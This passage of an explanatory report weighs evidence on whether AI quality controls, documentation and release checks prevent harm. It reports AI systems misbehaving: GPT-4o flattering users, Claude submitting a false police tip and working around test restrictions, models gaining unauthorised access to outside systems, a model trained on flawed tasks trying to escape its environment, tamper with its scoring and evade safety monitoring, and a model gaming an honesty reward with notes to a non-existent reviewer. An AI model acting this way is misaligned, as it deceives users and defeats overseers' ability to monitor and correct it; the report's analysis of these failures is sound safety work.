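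The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a similar approach called learning assurance. Engineers often draw ordinary software development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA and Daedalean, a company that makes machine learning systems for aircraft, turned this into a W. In the first V, the team manages the data, trains the model and checks what it has learned. In the second, it builds the model into the aircraft's software and verifies the result with more traditional methods. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), this shifts the focus of assurance to the correctness and completeness of the data, the model's performance and new verification methods.

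EASA's guidance so far covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) describes the agency's 2020 roadmap, which aimed for fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035.

The closest thing to a trial of learning assurance is a project with the US Federal Aviation Administration, described in *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023). It examined a Daedalean system that finds runways by camera when satellite navigation fails. The system detected runways from up to 5 km away, and the project found learning assurance's W-shaped process compatible with the American regulatory framework. This shows that a regulator could work with the process, but not that the process makes aircraft safer than a cheaper one would.

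No trial appears to have compared models built under AMLAS, learning assurance, the device risk-management guidance or a predetermined change control plan with similar models built without them. Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating AMLAS through case studies, which will provide qualitative insights. Researchers could run a small experiment by giving several teams the same data with the same hidden flaws, such as mislabelled scans or a missing group of patients, asking half the teams to follow AMLAS, and counting how many flaws each team finds before release.

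### General-purpose models

Quality controls start from an intended use. A nodule detector has one, but a large language model has no single intended use, because people use it to write code, plan holidays and ask about their medication. A risk analysis could never cover everything people might do with it. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS mainly concerns traditional machine learning rather than generative models.

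The controls become usable again once somebody builds a specific product. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise discharge letters can name a hazard (the summary leaves out an allergy), write a requirement and test it on real letters. Bisconti and Galisai similarly recommend that general standards define the methods and evidence, and that standards for each sector set the thresholds. The weakness is that neither the hospital nor the model's developer knows both the model and its use.

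*From Silos to Systems* (2024) analyses hazards more broadly by applying system-theoretic process analysis to AI systems that generate images from text. This method looks for dangerous interactions between people, organisations and software as well as for broken parts. Trials of the resulting guide with students and in workshops show that people can learn it, but not that it prevents harm.

Requirements for such models tend to be ambiguous, and in the inventory system study, process discipline did little to reduce severe development defects when requirements were unclear. Suppose a developer requires its model to answer medical questions "safely" and asks two doctors to grade 200 answers. If they disagree about 20, the model's score could shift by up to ten percentage points depending on whose grades are used. Narrower requirements are easier to check, such as that the model must always tell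 someone who describes heart attack symptoms to call an ambulance. But even a long list of narrow requirements covers only the situations that someone thought of.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, which complicates verification. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a test should count as reproducible if the measured properties stay stable under controlled variation, even when the wording changes. Testers therefore have to ask the same question many times. If the model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question 1% of the time, a single test will miss it 99% of the time. By the success-run formula, testers would have to ask that one question 299 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once.

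Even a large evaluation may not predict what happens after release. If a model answers 10,000 test questions without one dangerous reply, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At 10 million conversations a day, that could mean 3,000 dangerous replies daily. This calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble real ones, which is doubtful. Bisconti and Galisai warn that benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching, that small shifts in the data can cause large drops in performance, and that harmful behaviour can emerge from complex interactions with prompts and tools. A model might also behave differently if something reveals that it is being tested.

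Developers update these models often, and a full evaluation after every update may be too expensive. Bisconti and Galisai propose deciding in advance which changes require a formal reassessment, which need periodic testing and which the developer can watch through continuous monitoring. A new sentence in the standing instructions or access to a new tool can also change what the model does without any retraining. Change control should cover those edits too. They are easier to control than retraining because they are short, readable and reversible.

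Records and limits on access still work with little change. A log of the tools the model used and what it told them to do helps an investigator even if nobody can explain the model's reasoning. Where nobody knows what level of performance is safe enough, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing the model in stages and monitoring for early signs of harm. Monitoring catches only failures that produce a detectable sign. A deleted file leaves a trace in the log, but a confident, wrong answer about a drug dose looks much like a right one.

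## Does documenting models and datasets change what developers do?

People have to judge a trained model by its data and test results, which they can do only if someone has written these down. Machine learning researchers have developed two standard documents for this, datasheets and model cards. A datasheet records why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed the idea, which comes from electronics, where each component has a sheet listing its properties. A model card describes a trained model's purpose, training, test results and limits.

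Documenting a model or dataset could prevent harm in two ways. Writing the document may make developers think, because they have to find out which patients a dataset leaves out before they can state it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists this as one goal of datasheets, which are meant to help the people who write them anticipate ethical problems. Reading the document may prevent misuse, because a developer who learns that a set of chest scans came only from adults has a reason not to use it for children.

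### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested the effect of reading a datasheet. She gave 23 machine learning practitioners and students a brief from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to detect faces in its shops, recognise repeat thieves and eventually spot suspicious behaviour. She also gave them 171 photographs, chosen so that about 71% seemed to show men and 89% white people. Eleven participants, picked at random, got a datasheet as well, which stated that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to publication.

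The participants spent about 25 minutes planning how to use the data, thinking aloud as they worked. Ten of the 11 who had a datasheet opened it. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. If datasheets had no effect, a gap at least this wide in their favour would still appear about 15% of the time in groups this small, so the result is only suggestive. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so many participants may already have been thinking about race and policing.

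Boyd then interviewed everyone, ending with a direct question about ethical or legal problems. By the end, 22 of the 23 participants had named at least one. The other participant had a datasheet but never opened it. Most participants evidently knew enough to see a problem, and a direct question helped them notice it about as well as a datasheet did. Boyd suggests asking such questions at irregular intervals, because people who see the same question on every form may learn to answer "no" out of habit.

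Participants who noticed a problem did not always know how to fix it. One planned to darken the skin in photographs of light-skinned people, and another considered this before deciding it was a bad idea. Four participants, all of whom had a datasheet, thought of replacing the dataset. No participant built the system, so the experiment measured attention and intentions, not harm.

Boyd's participants read a datasheet that someone else had written, and there is less evidence about the effects of writing one. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers had 14 practitioners at one large technology company answer questions from the datasheet template and then interviewed them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether writing the answers changed how anyone handled their data.

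### What developers leave out

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, encourages them to add model cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found in *What's documented in AI?* that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 had cards. They searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

| Section of the card | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
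|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to describe how they had built a model than where it fails. Even completed limitations sections may not help much, because 89% of those among the top 100 models contained disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is not meant for production. Such disclaimers protect the developer more than they inform the user. Evaluation sections tended to give one overall score, which would have hidden the invented nodule detector's misses on low-dose scans.

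These figures are four years old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 more recent cards from the same site. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. About 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and only about 20% dealt with how to interpret the model's workings. The high figure for evaluation does not prove progress since 2022, because the two teams chose cards and defined completeness differently. The pattern is similar, though, with technical details well covered and safety information patchy.

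Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each card took about 40 minutes. They compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models. Downloads of the first batch of 26 models rose by about 2%, as did those of the comparison models. Weekly downloads of the second batch of 16 rose by 29%, while those of the comparison models did not change significantly.

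The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and affected the comparison models too. With so few models, much of the 29% could be due to chance.

Downloads are also a poor measure of safety, because good cards might reduce them. For example, a clinic should be less likely to download a model after reading on its card that nobody has tested it on medical text. The experiment suggests that documentation can increase a model's downloads, but nobody recorded what users did with the models.

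### Research checklists

Conferences have tried to improve researchers' habits with checklists. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced one in 2019 on which authors stated whether their papers reported details such as how they had run their experiments. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), 34% of reviewers said the answers were useful for judging the submission. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) reports that at two language-processing conferences in 2021, 17% of reviewers found a similar checklist very useful and 60% somewhat useful. The NeurIPS reviewers could also reply that they had not read the answers, which probably explains part of the difference.

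*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 52,328 experimental papers from five leading AI conferences for seven items, including shared code, public data and a description of the hardware. Between 2014 and 2024, the proportion of papers with both shared code and public data rose from 11% to 64%.

Checklists probably don't explain most of the rise, because it began years before the first one was introduced. Coakley and colleagues compared how fast each of the seven items was improving at each conference before and after the conference introduced a checklist or, in one case, an optional statement. Improvement was faster afterwards in 15 of the 35 comparisons, slightly fewer than expected by chance. This test is slightly biased against checklists, because reporting that is already common has less room to improve.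 For example, 91% of papers used public data by 2024.

Descriptions of hardware were the exception. At NeurIPS, the proportion of papers that included one had been growing by 0.8 percentage points a year, and it grew by 11.7 points a year after the checklist was introduced. Authors know what computers they used, but many had perhaps never thought to mention it. A checklist seems well suited to prompting for such details.

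Checklist questions that call for thought get worse answers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the published checklists for 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. In the main programme, 53% of authors did not discuss the potential risks of their work, and about one in six of those who answered "no" left the reason blank. Across all questions, 45% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or had ten words or fewer. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictory answers.

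Word count is a crude test, because a short answer such as "we used only public, licensed data" may be complete, and some papers carry little risk. But the blanks and contradictions are hard to excuse, especially since the authors seem to have known that the conference would publish their answers. In Boyd's interviews, almost everyone could name a problem when a person asked. An interviewer can wait for an answer and ask follow-up questions, which isn't possible with a form.

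The checklist studies all measured how complete the documentation was, or how complete reviewers thought it was. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of papers with reproducible results rose from 28% to 64%, but they inferred this from the documentation. They based the estimate on an earlier study in which researchers reproduced the results of six of the seven papers that shared code and data, and five of the 15 that shared only data. None of these studies measured whether models became less harmful.

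### Rebuilding the record for a regulator

Researchers who write conference papers face few consequences for a careless answer, but companies that handle personal data or build high-risk AI in the EU may face fines. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang, Groth and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people in the EU who work with such systems, including data scientists at banks and compliance staff at audit firms.

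Even under legal pressure, teams usually wrote datasheets and model cards after the work was done, and these soon went out of date. One engineer's team drew diagrams of where its data had come from only when something went wrong. A data scientist in banking spent weeks every year on a 200-page report that explained the team's technical work in plain language. To retrace one dataset from its source to the final model, the data scientist would have had to go through five teams and seven tools.

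This had several causes. Many people handled the data, and those who collected it often did not know what mattered to those who trained the model. The software recorded that a new version of a model used an extra data source, but not why somebody had added it or whether the law allowed that use. Performance reviews and project schedules rarely took this work into account. Some teams treated legal approval as a one-time step and then changed the system freely until the next major review.

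Documentation written after a decision comes too late to change it. Suppose a bank's engineers add postcodes to a credit model in March, and in November an auditor asks why. Whoever answers will look for a good reason, which may not be the real one. If the engineers had had to answer the same question in March, somebody might have noticed that postcodes can stand in for ethnicity. The reconstructed record can still help an investigator find out which model used which data.

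The interviewees came mostly from large companies, and the researchers could not check their accounts against internal records. Still, people have little reason to make up their own failings, so the accounts may well understate the problem.

Better documents would not have solved everything, because some companies lacked a person whose job was to act. One engineer described knowing that a model performed badly for some groups and wanting to fix it, while the business wanted the model live. In another company, the data team and the legal department each assumed that the other was reviewing certain procedures.

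### A safety document, a safety lead or both

Varying documents and responsibilities separately is hard in a real company, but researchers can do it with teams of AI agents, which are language models that write code, run programs and send messages to carry out tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams*.

In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and untreated sepsis is fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget would pay to treat only 14. The agents therefore had to choose between staying within budget and saving more patients, and the researchers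 measured the proportion of sepsis cases that each program caught.

A single agent usually put more weight on safety than a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower. With two of the other models, the gap was five points or less.

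The researchers then tested three changes to how the team worked. In the first, the manager wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe and shared it with every programmer before the work began. In the second, the manager made one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change anyone's code. The third combined both changes. A second task was to build a program that recommends news articles, where the goal of attracting readers conflicted with avoiding misinformation. The table gives the average gain over the unmodified team, in percentage points.

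| Change to the team | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Document and lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent working alone | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The experiment therefore tests the document and the assigned responsibility separately and together. Assigning a lead made much more difference than the document in the sepsis task, but had no detectable effect on average in the news task, where the document helped a little. Only the combination worked fairly reliably across tasks and models. A team with both still did worse than a single agent at avoiding misinformation, so the simplest remedy may sometimes be to use a single agent.

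Group chat helped some models and not others. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The successful arrangement gave one agent both the duty to check the whole system and the power to fix it, so the separate effects of responsibility and authority cannot be determined from this experiment.

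To find out why the changes worked, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether anyone had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 76% of the gain from a safety lead but only 6% of the gain from the document. The document did not lead agents to test more, and the researchers infer that it instead made each programmer's own choices more cautious. In the news task, the three behaviours explained little of any gain, so the explanation may not hold generally.

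This is weak evidence about documents for people. A model card describes a finished product, whereas the safety document stated a goal before work started. A language model given such a document with its task is also likely to treat it much like an instruction, while an engineer may never open the file. The result for the safety lead seems more likely to carry over to human teams, because the failure resembles the one at the company where the data team and the legal department each relied on the other. But that is an analogy, and nobody has run the experiment with people.

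Missed sepsis cases are the outcome closest to harm in these studies, although the patients were synthetic records. A higher score did not necessarily mean a better program, since a program that treated everybody would catch every case at four times the permitted cost. The gains show that teams weighed safety against money differently, not that they became better at diagnosis.

### When AI writes the record

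In the sepsis experiment, an AI agent wrote the safety document for other agents to read. AI also drafts documentation for people, and was doing so long before the current models. Of the 639 Hugging Face cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 had text straight from the template of an automatic model-building tool. Without those 542 cards, only 0.3% of cards would have had the section, instead of 2.0%. Liang and colleagues welcomed this because the tools reported carbon emissions that developers would otherwise have ignored.

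The strongest case for automating documentation is that software can copy a data version, a training date or a measured emission into a record more reliably than an engineer can remember it. Language models can now draft the harder sections too. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes a tool that generates reports on a model's risks. In a preliminary study, developers compared its reports with the risk sections of the original model cards and rated the generated reports higher on every measure, even though the researchers had chosen models whose cards had fairly detailed risk sections. But the study measured only developers' opinions and did not test whether they went on to use a model more safely.

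If such reports are accurate, AI could make it much easier to get the benefits of reading documentation. The benefits of writing it may be lost, because a developer who approves a generated paragraph about missing patient groups may never have looked for them in the data. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) aims to infer which task a dataset is meant for. That may work when the accompanying text gives enough clues. But a model cannot recover a reason that nobody recorded, and if asked why a hospital excluded certain scans, it could easily produce a plausible but wrong explanation. Some of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed already used AI assistants to summarise code, but still had to edit documents by hand to keep them in line with the real system.

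Fluent generated text can also hide informative gaps. One of Boyd's participants dismissed most of the datasheet as irrelevant until reaching a question about whether anyone had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs. No one had, and the participant began to feel uncomfortable about the whole project. If a generated paragraph about the importance of privacy had filled that space, the participant might not have felt uneasy.

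Measures of completeness will also mean less. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for checklist explanations, which a language model can meet in seconds. Using AI to check the forms has a similar weakness. In 2024, NeurIPS tried an AI assistant that compared authors' checklist answers with their papers. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that the assistant could check whether a paper claimed to report error bars, but not whether the authors had run the experiments, so an author who invented the results could still pass.

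A company could instead have the AI question the developer. The AI could fill in the facts from the system's logs, then ask why the team left out a group of patients and whether anyone has checked the labels. Boyd's interviews suggest that direct questions work, at least on people who aren't yet tired of them. Researchers could use her set-up to test this by giving engineers the same flawed dataset and having some write the datasheet themselves, some approve an AI-written one and some answer an AI's questions. They could then count the flaws each group fixes.

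## Would quality controls have prevented recent failures at AI companies?

Experiments with flawed datasets and teams of agents show how people and models respond to a document, but not what happens inside a company that wants to release a product. The best evidence of how companies behave comes from AI developers' own accounts of their failures. For each failure, we should ask which control applied, whether the company had it, whether people followed it, and whether following it would have changed the outcome.

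| Incident | Control that applied | Did it exist? | Did people follow it? | Would following it have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a flattering version of its GPT-4o model (April 2025) | A test that can block a release | Not for flattery | There was nothing to follow | A suitable test probably would have |
| Someone rewrites the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot, Grok (May 2025) | Change control | Yes | No | Probably |
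| Anthropic's Claude sends the police a false tip during a test (July 2026) | Limits on what the model may do in a test | Yes, with a gap | Mostly | No, because the limits did not mention forms |
| Anthropic takes ten weeks to notice the tip | Monitoring of test runs | Only in part | Apparently | Only by luck |

Only the Grok incident clearly involved people breaking an existing rule. In the others, the control was missing or incomplete, so an auditor who checked only whether staff followed the written procedures might have found little wrong.

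### The flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. ("Sycophancy" is the field's word for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.)

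OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

The combined model then went through the usual checks. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some of the experienced OpenAI staff who talk to each new model felt that this one was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI weighed the good results against these concerns, which the testers could not quantify, and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

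OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on it. But no release test checked the model against that section. A traceability table listing the tests for each part of the Model Spec would have had an empty cell for sycophancy.

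Filling that cell would not have been very hard. Testers could show the model 200 weak business plans, each once with no comment and once with a note that the user has just resigned to pursue it, and count how often the model's verdict changes. Suppose it changes for 20 plans with the old model and 50 with the new one. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance, and a limit of 30 changed verdicts, set in advance, would have stopped the release.

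OpenAI also had no rule requiring it to act on the testers' doubts. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and invented facts were used more to track progress. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

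It is hard to estimate how many good updates OpenAI would block by keeping that promise, because it does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers have doubts about that one and about three of the nine good ones. Letting doubts block a release would then stop three good updates for every bad one. That may well be worthwhile for a product that had 500 million weekly users, the figure in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but a single bad release is not enough evidence to decide.

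### Grok's instructions

A chatbot's system prompt is the standing instructions it receives with every question. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on the social network X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Its replies that week included claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that the change was unauthorised and violated its policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that someone had got around the company's existing review process for prompt changes.

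A reviewer would probably have objected to an instruction like that, so this is the clearest case where following an existing procedure would have helped. It would have helped less if the reviewer had been junior to the person making the change and reluctant to object.

Software that blocks each prompt change until a colleague approves it is a stronger control than a rule requiring approval, because an employee in a hurry can ignore the rule but would have to bypass the software. xAI promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began to publish Grok's prompts so that outsiders could comment on every change. Publication may expose a bad change quickly, but usually only after it has taken effect, and only if the published text matches the prompt in use.

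xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025). Whatever corrective action xAI took after February, it did not stop another unapproved prompt from reaching the public three months later. The company may have closed one route and overlooked another.

Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll that month. The Decoder noted that xAI had not said whether the 14 May change was responsible. A company that records which prompt was running when its chatbot gave each reply can answer that kind of question in minutes.

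### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic says that most of these behaviours involved the model working around a restriction when it could have stopped, and that the real-world impact was minimal.

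Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the department. The police later found it in the site's records.

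According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a blog post that quotes Anthropic's report and the news coverage, the test instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms. Somebody had evidently thought about the hazards, but the list they wrote was incomplete.

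A longer list would have prevented this tip but would not be dependable, because a model may not follow its instructions. Fortune reports that in another case a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before that step. Saved copies of web pages would be safer, because submitting a form on a copy sends nothing to the real site. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

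The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and most of that delay was in detection. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to TechCrunch's reporting as relayed by Bot Mutiny. It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic gives the date as 8 October and says it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by up to ten weeks, and a strict rule on reporting incidents by about nine days.

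Anthropic had described the weakness in its monitoring before it found the tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company reviews one run in 20, a single bad run has a 95% chance of not being reviewed. Even a reviewer who sees the run may miss the problem when looking for break-ins, because the police site invites visitors to fill in a form.

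According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests. This is weak evidence that the tools would block new cases, because the engineers knew about the described ones when they built the tools.

A search of old records can also miss incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts to find such cases, but that the scan left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while preparing complete records for METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models, and found another incident in the omitted transcripts.

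### Checking the training tasks

Another Anthropic episode comes closest to a test of quality controls at an AI developer. Much of a modern model's training consists of automatically scored practice tasks called reinforcement learning environments. If a task rewards the model for writing a program that passes a set of tests, and the model can earn full marks by tampering with the tests, training will teach it to tamper. Developers call this reward hacking.

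By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It had also found that some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April the company stopped all changes to training tasks for roughly a month. It set a specification that every task had to meet, rebuilt its review process and required each repaired task to pass review again before returning to training.

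These are ordinary quality controls, namely written requirements, verification and change control. Using them, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for reward hacking, misconfiguration or other faults. But in a familiar failure, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so some flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

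To see what training without these protections might do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, tampered with its own scoring and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than the publicly available models that Anthropic tested.

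The experiment is good evidence that flawed tasks can make a model dangerous, so removing them plausibly helps. It doesn't show how much harm the controls prevented. Anthropic picked the 80 tasks because they were flawed, but in ordinary training they would have been mixed with many more sound ones. The public models had also received other training meant to improve their behaviour. A closer test would train two models on the same mixture of tasks, except that the flagged ones would be removed for one model.

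Anthropic suspects that the controls may have prevented more severe incidents, and that gaps in them may have contributed to the ones that happened. It acknowledges that its wider safety work that spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. In the incidents it disclosed in July, a partner's test environment was mistakenly open to the internet. This is a supplier control issue, and Anthropic now asks partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated.

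### When nobody knows which test to run

Most of these were process failures, meaning somebody at the company already knew enough to prevent them. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Engineers also know that a model given unrestricted access to live websites can affect those sites.

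A failure of knowledge is different because nobody knows beforehand what to test for. Anthropic mentions an OpenAI evaluation in which models escaped from a sealed test environment through a vulnerability nobody knew about. An honest engineer filling in a form would have recorded the environment as sealed. More such records would not have helped, but monitoring for unexpected connections might have.

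OpenAI's case involved both kinds of failure. A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem with the update, but the company also says it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. That is a failure of validation, because people's use of the product had moved away from what its makers had in mind. No written requirement would have revealed this change, but regular reviews of how people were using the product might have.

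When a company discovers a problem it had not known to look for, corrective action should make checking for that problem routine. Anthropic did not detect that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to reward hacking until late in its training, and has since been building tools to monitor for such behaviour. In February 2026, its engineers noticed that a newer model, Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

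Sometimes a company knows about a problem but has no reliable fix. Anthropic's preliminary view is that two faults in its models contributed to the July incidents. The models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in its published reports on earlier models, but documenting them did not remove them. In such cases, a quality system can require barriers and monitoring while researchers look for a fix.

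### The failures that outsiders never see

Picking the right control is easy once the failure is known. OpenAI's reviewers had to decide which of many possible faults to test for, and flattery stands out now because it caused the trouble. The panel that FDA asked to judge whether design controls would have prevented past recalls also had the benefit of hindsight.

Published incidents also don't include failures that controls prevented. Suppose one company prepares ten harmful updates and its checks stop nine, while another prepares one harmful update and has no checks. Each has one public failure. An outsider who studies only those two failures may conclude that checks make no difference, because they failed at the first company and were missing at the second.

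Companies that publish less can look safer, too. In September 2026, Google was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). It then emerged that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, dates the test to May and reports that Google did not disclose it until the Wall Street Journal approached the company. Google says that the model stopped each time. A safety ranking in August based on published incidents would have put Google near the top because it had not disclosed this one, much as a device maker that ignores complaints will have fewer recalls.

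The available accounts come from the companies involved, which have an interest in how outsiders judge them. Calling a change an "unauthorised modification" blames an individual rather than the system that let the change through. Anthropic stresses that its cases had minimal impact. The Philadelphia police, however, stressed how serious it was for an AI system to present fabricated information as if it came from a person with knowledge of a murder, according to a BBC report cited by Bot Mutiny.

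### Certificates and safety frameworks

One answer to this problem is an outside audit against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems published in 2023. A company that follows the standard must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose suitable controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have also announced certificates for particular AI or cloud products.

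Each certificate covers the activities within its stated scope, which the company proposes and the certifier audits. It doesn't show that the product passed any particular test, such as a test of whether it flatters users. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may give a harmful answer, and it doesn't meet all of European law's requirements for a quality system.

Anthropic announced its certificate a year and a half before Claude sent the false tip, so a certified company can run a test on live websites with incomplete limits and fail to notice the result for ten weeks. The incident doesn't show that certification is useless, because nobody can know how many incidents Anthropic would have had without it. Workplace safety certificates did not prevent most injuries, so incidents at certified AI companies should be no surprise.

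Many developers have also published safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and which safeguards they will apply if a model has them. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. Outside assessments of companies' safety practices have mostly relied on public material. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, grades leading developers in its AI Safety Index using published documents and companies' answers to a survey. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on their public disclosures about keeping promises to the US government.

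Such scores reward disclosure, which is worth encouraging, but a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it. To check whether a company follows its framework, an assessor would need internal records, such as the date of each dangerous-capability test, the date of the release decision and the names of anyone who objected. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its security incidents. This should give outsiders a better account of what went wrong, but investigating particular incidents doesn't establish whether a company follows its framework in general. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure in October but said, in a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny, that it underscored the need for independent verification.

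Promises about a model's behaviour are easier to check than promises about procedures. Adler compared GPT-4o's answers with the Model Spec and could see that the model was breaking it, without access to OpenAI's meeting minutes. Anyone with an account could do the same, and a research group could do it systematically after every update.

### When a check delays a repair

Release controls can also delay a fix. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the updated model was behaving badly. That night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the old model, which took about 24 hours. If every prompt change had required a week of tests and a committee's approval, users would have had the flattering model for another week. The DevOps surveys similarly linked outside approval with slower recovery.

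But the ability to change a chatbot's instructions late at night also allowed the unauthorised change to Grok. Hurried repairs can also do damage, as the ventilator maker with the sticking valve found. OpenAI spread its return to the old model over a day, partly to avoid introducing new problems.

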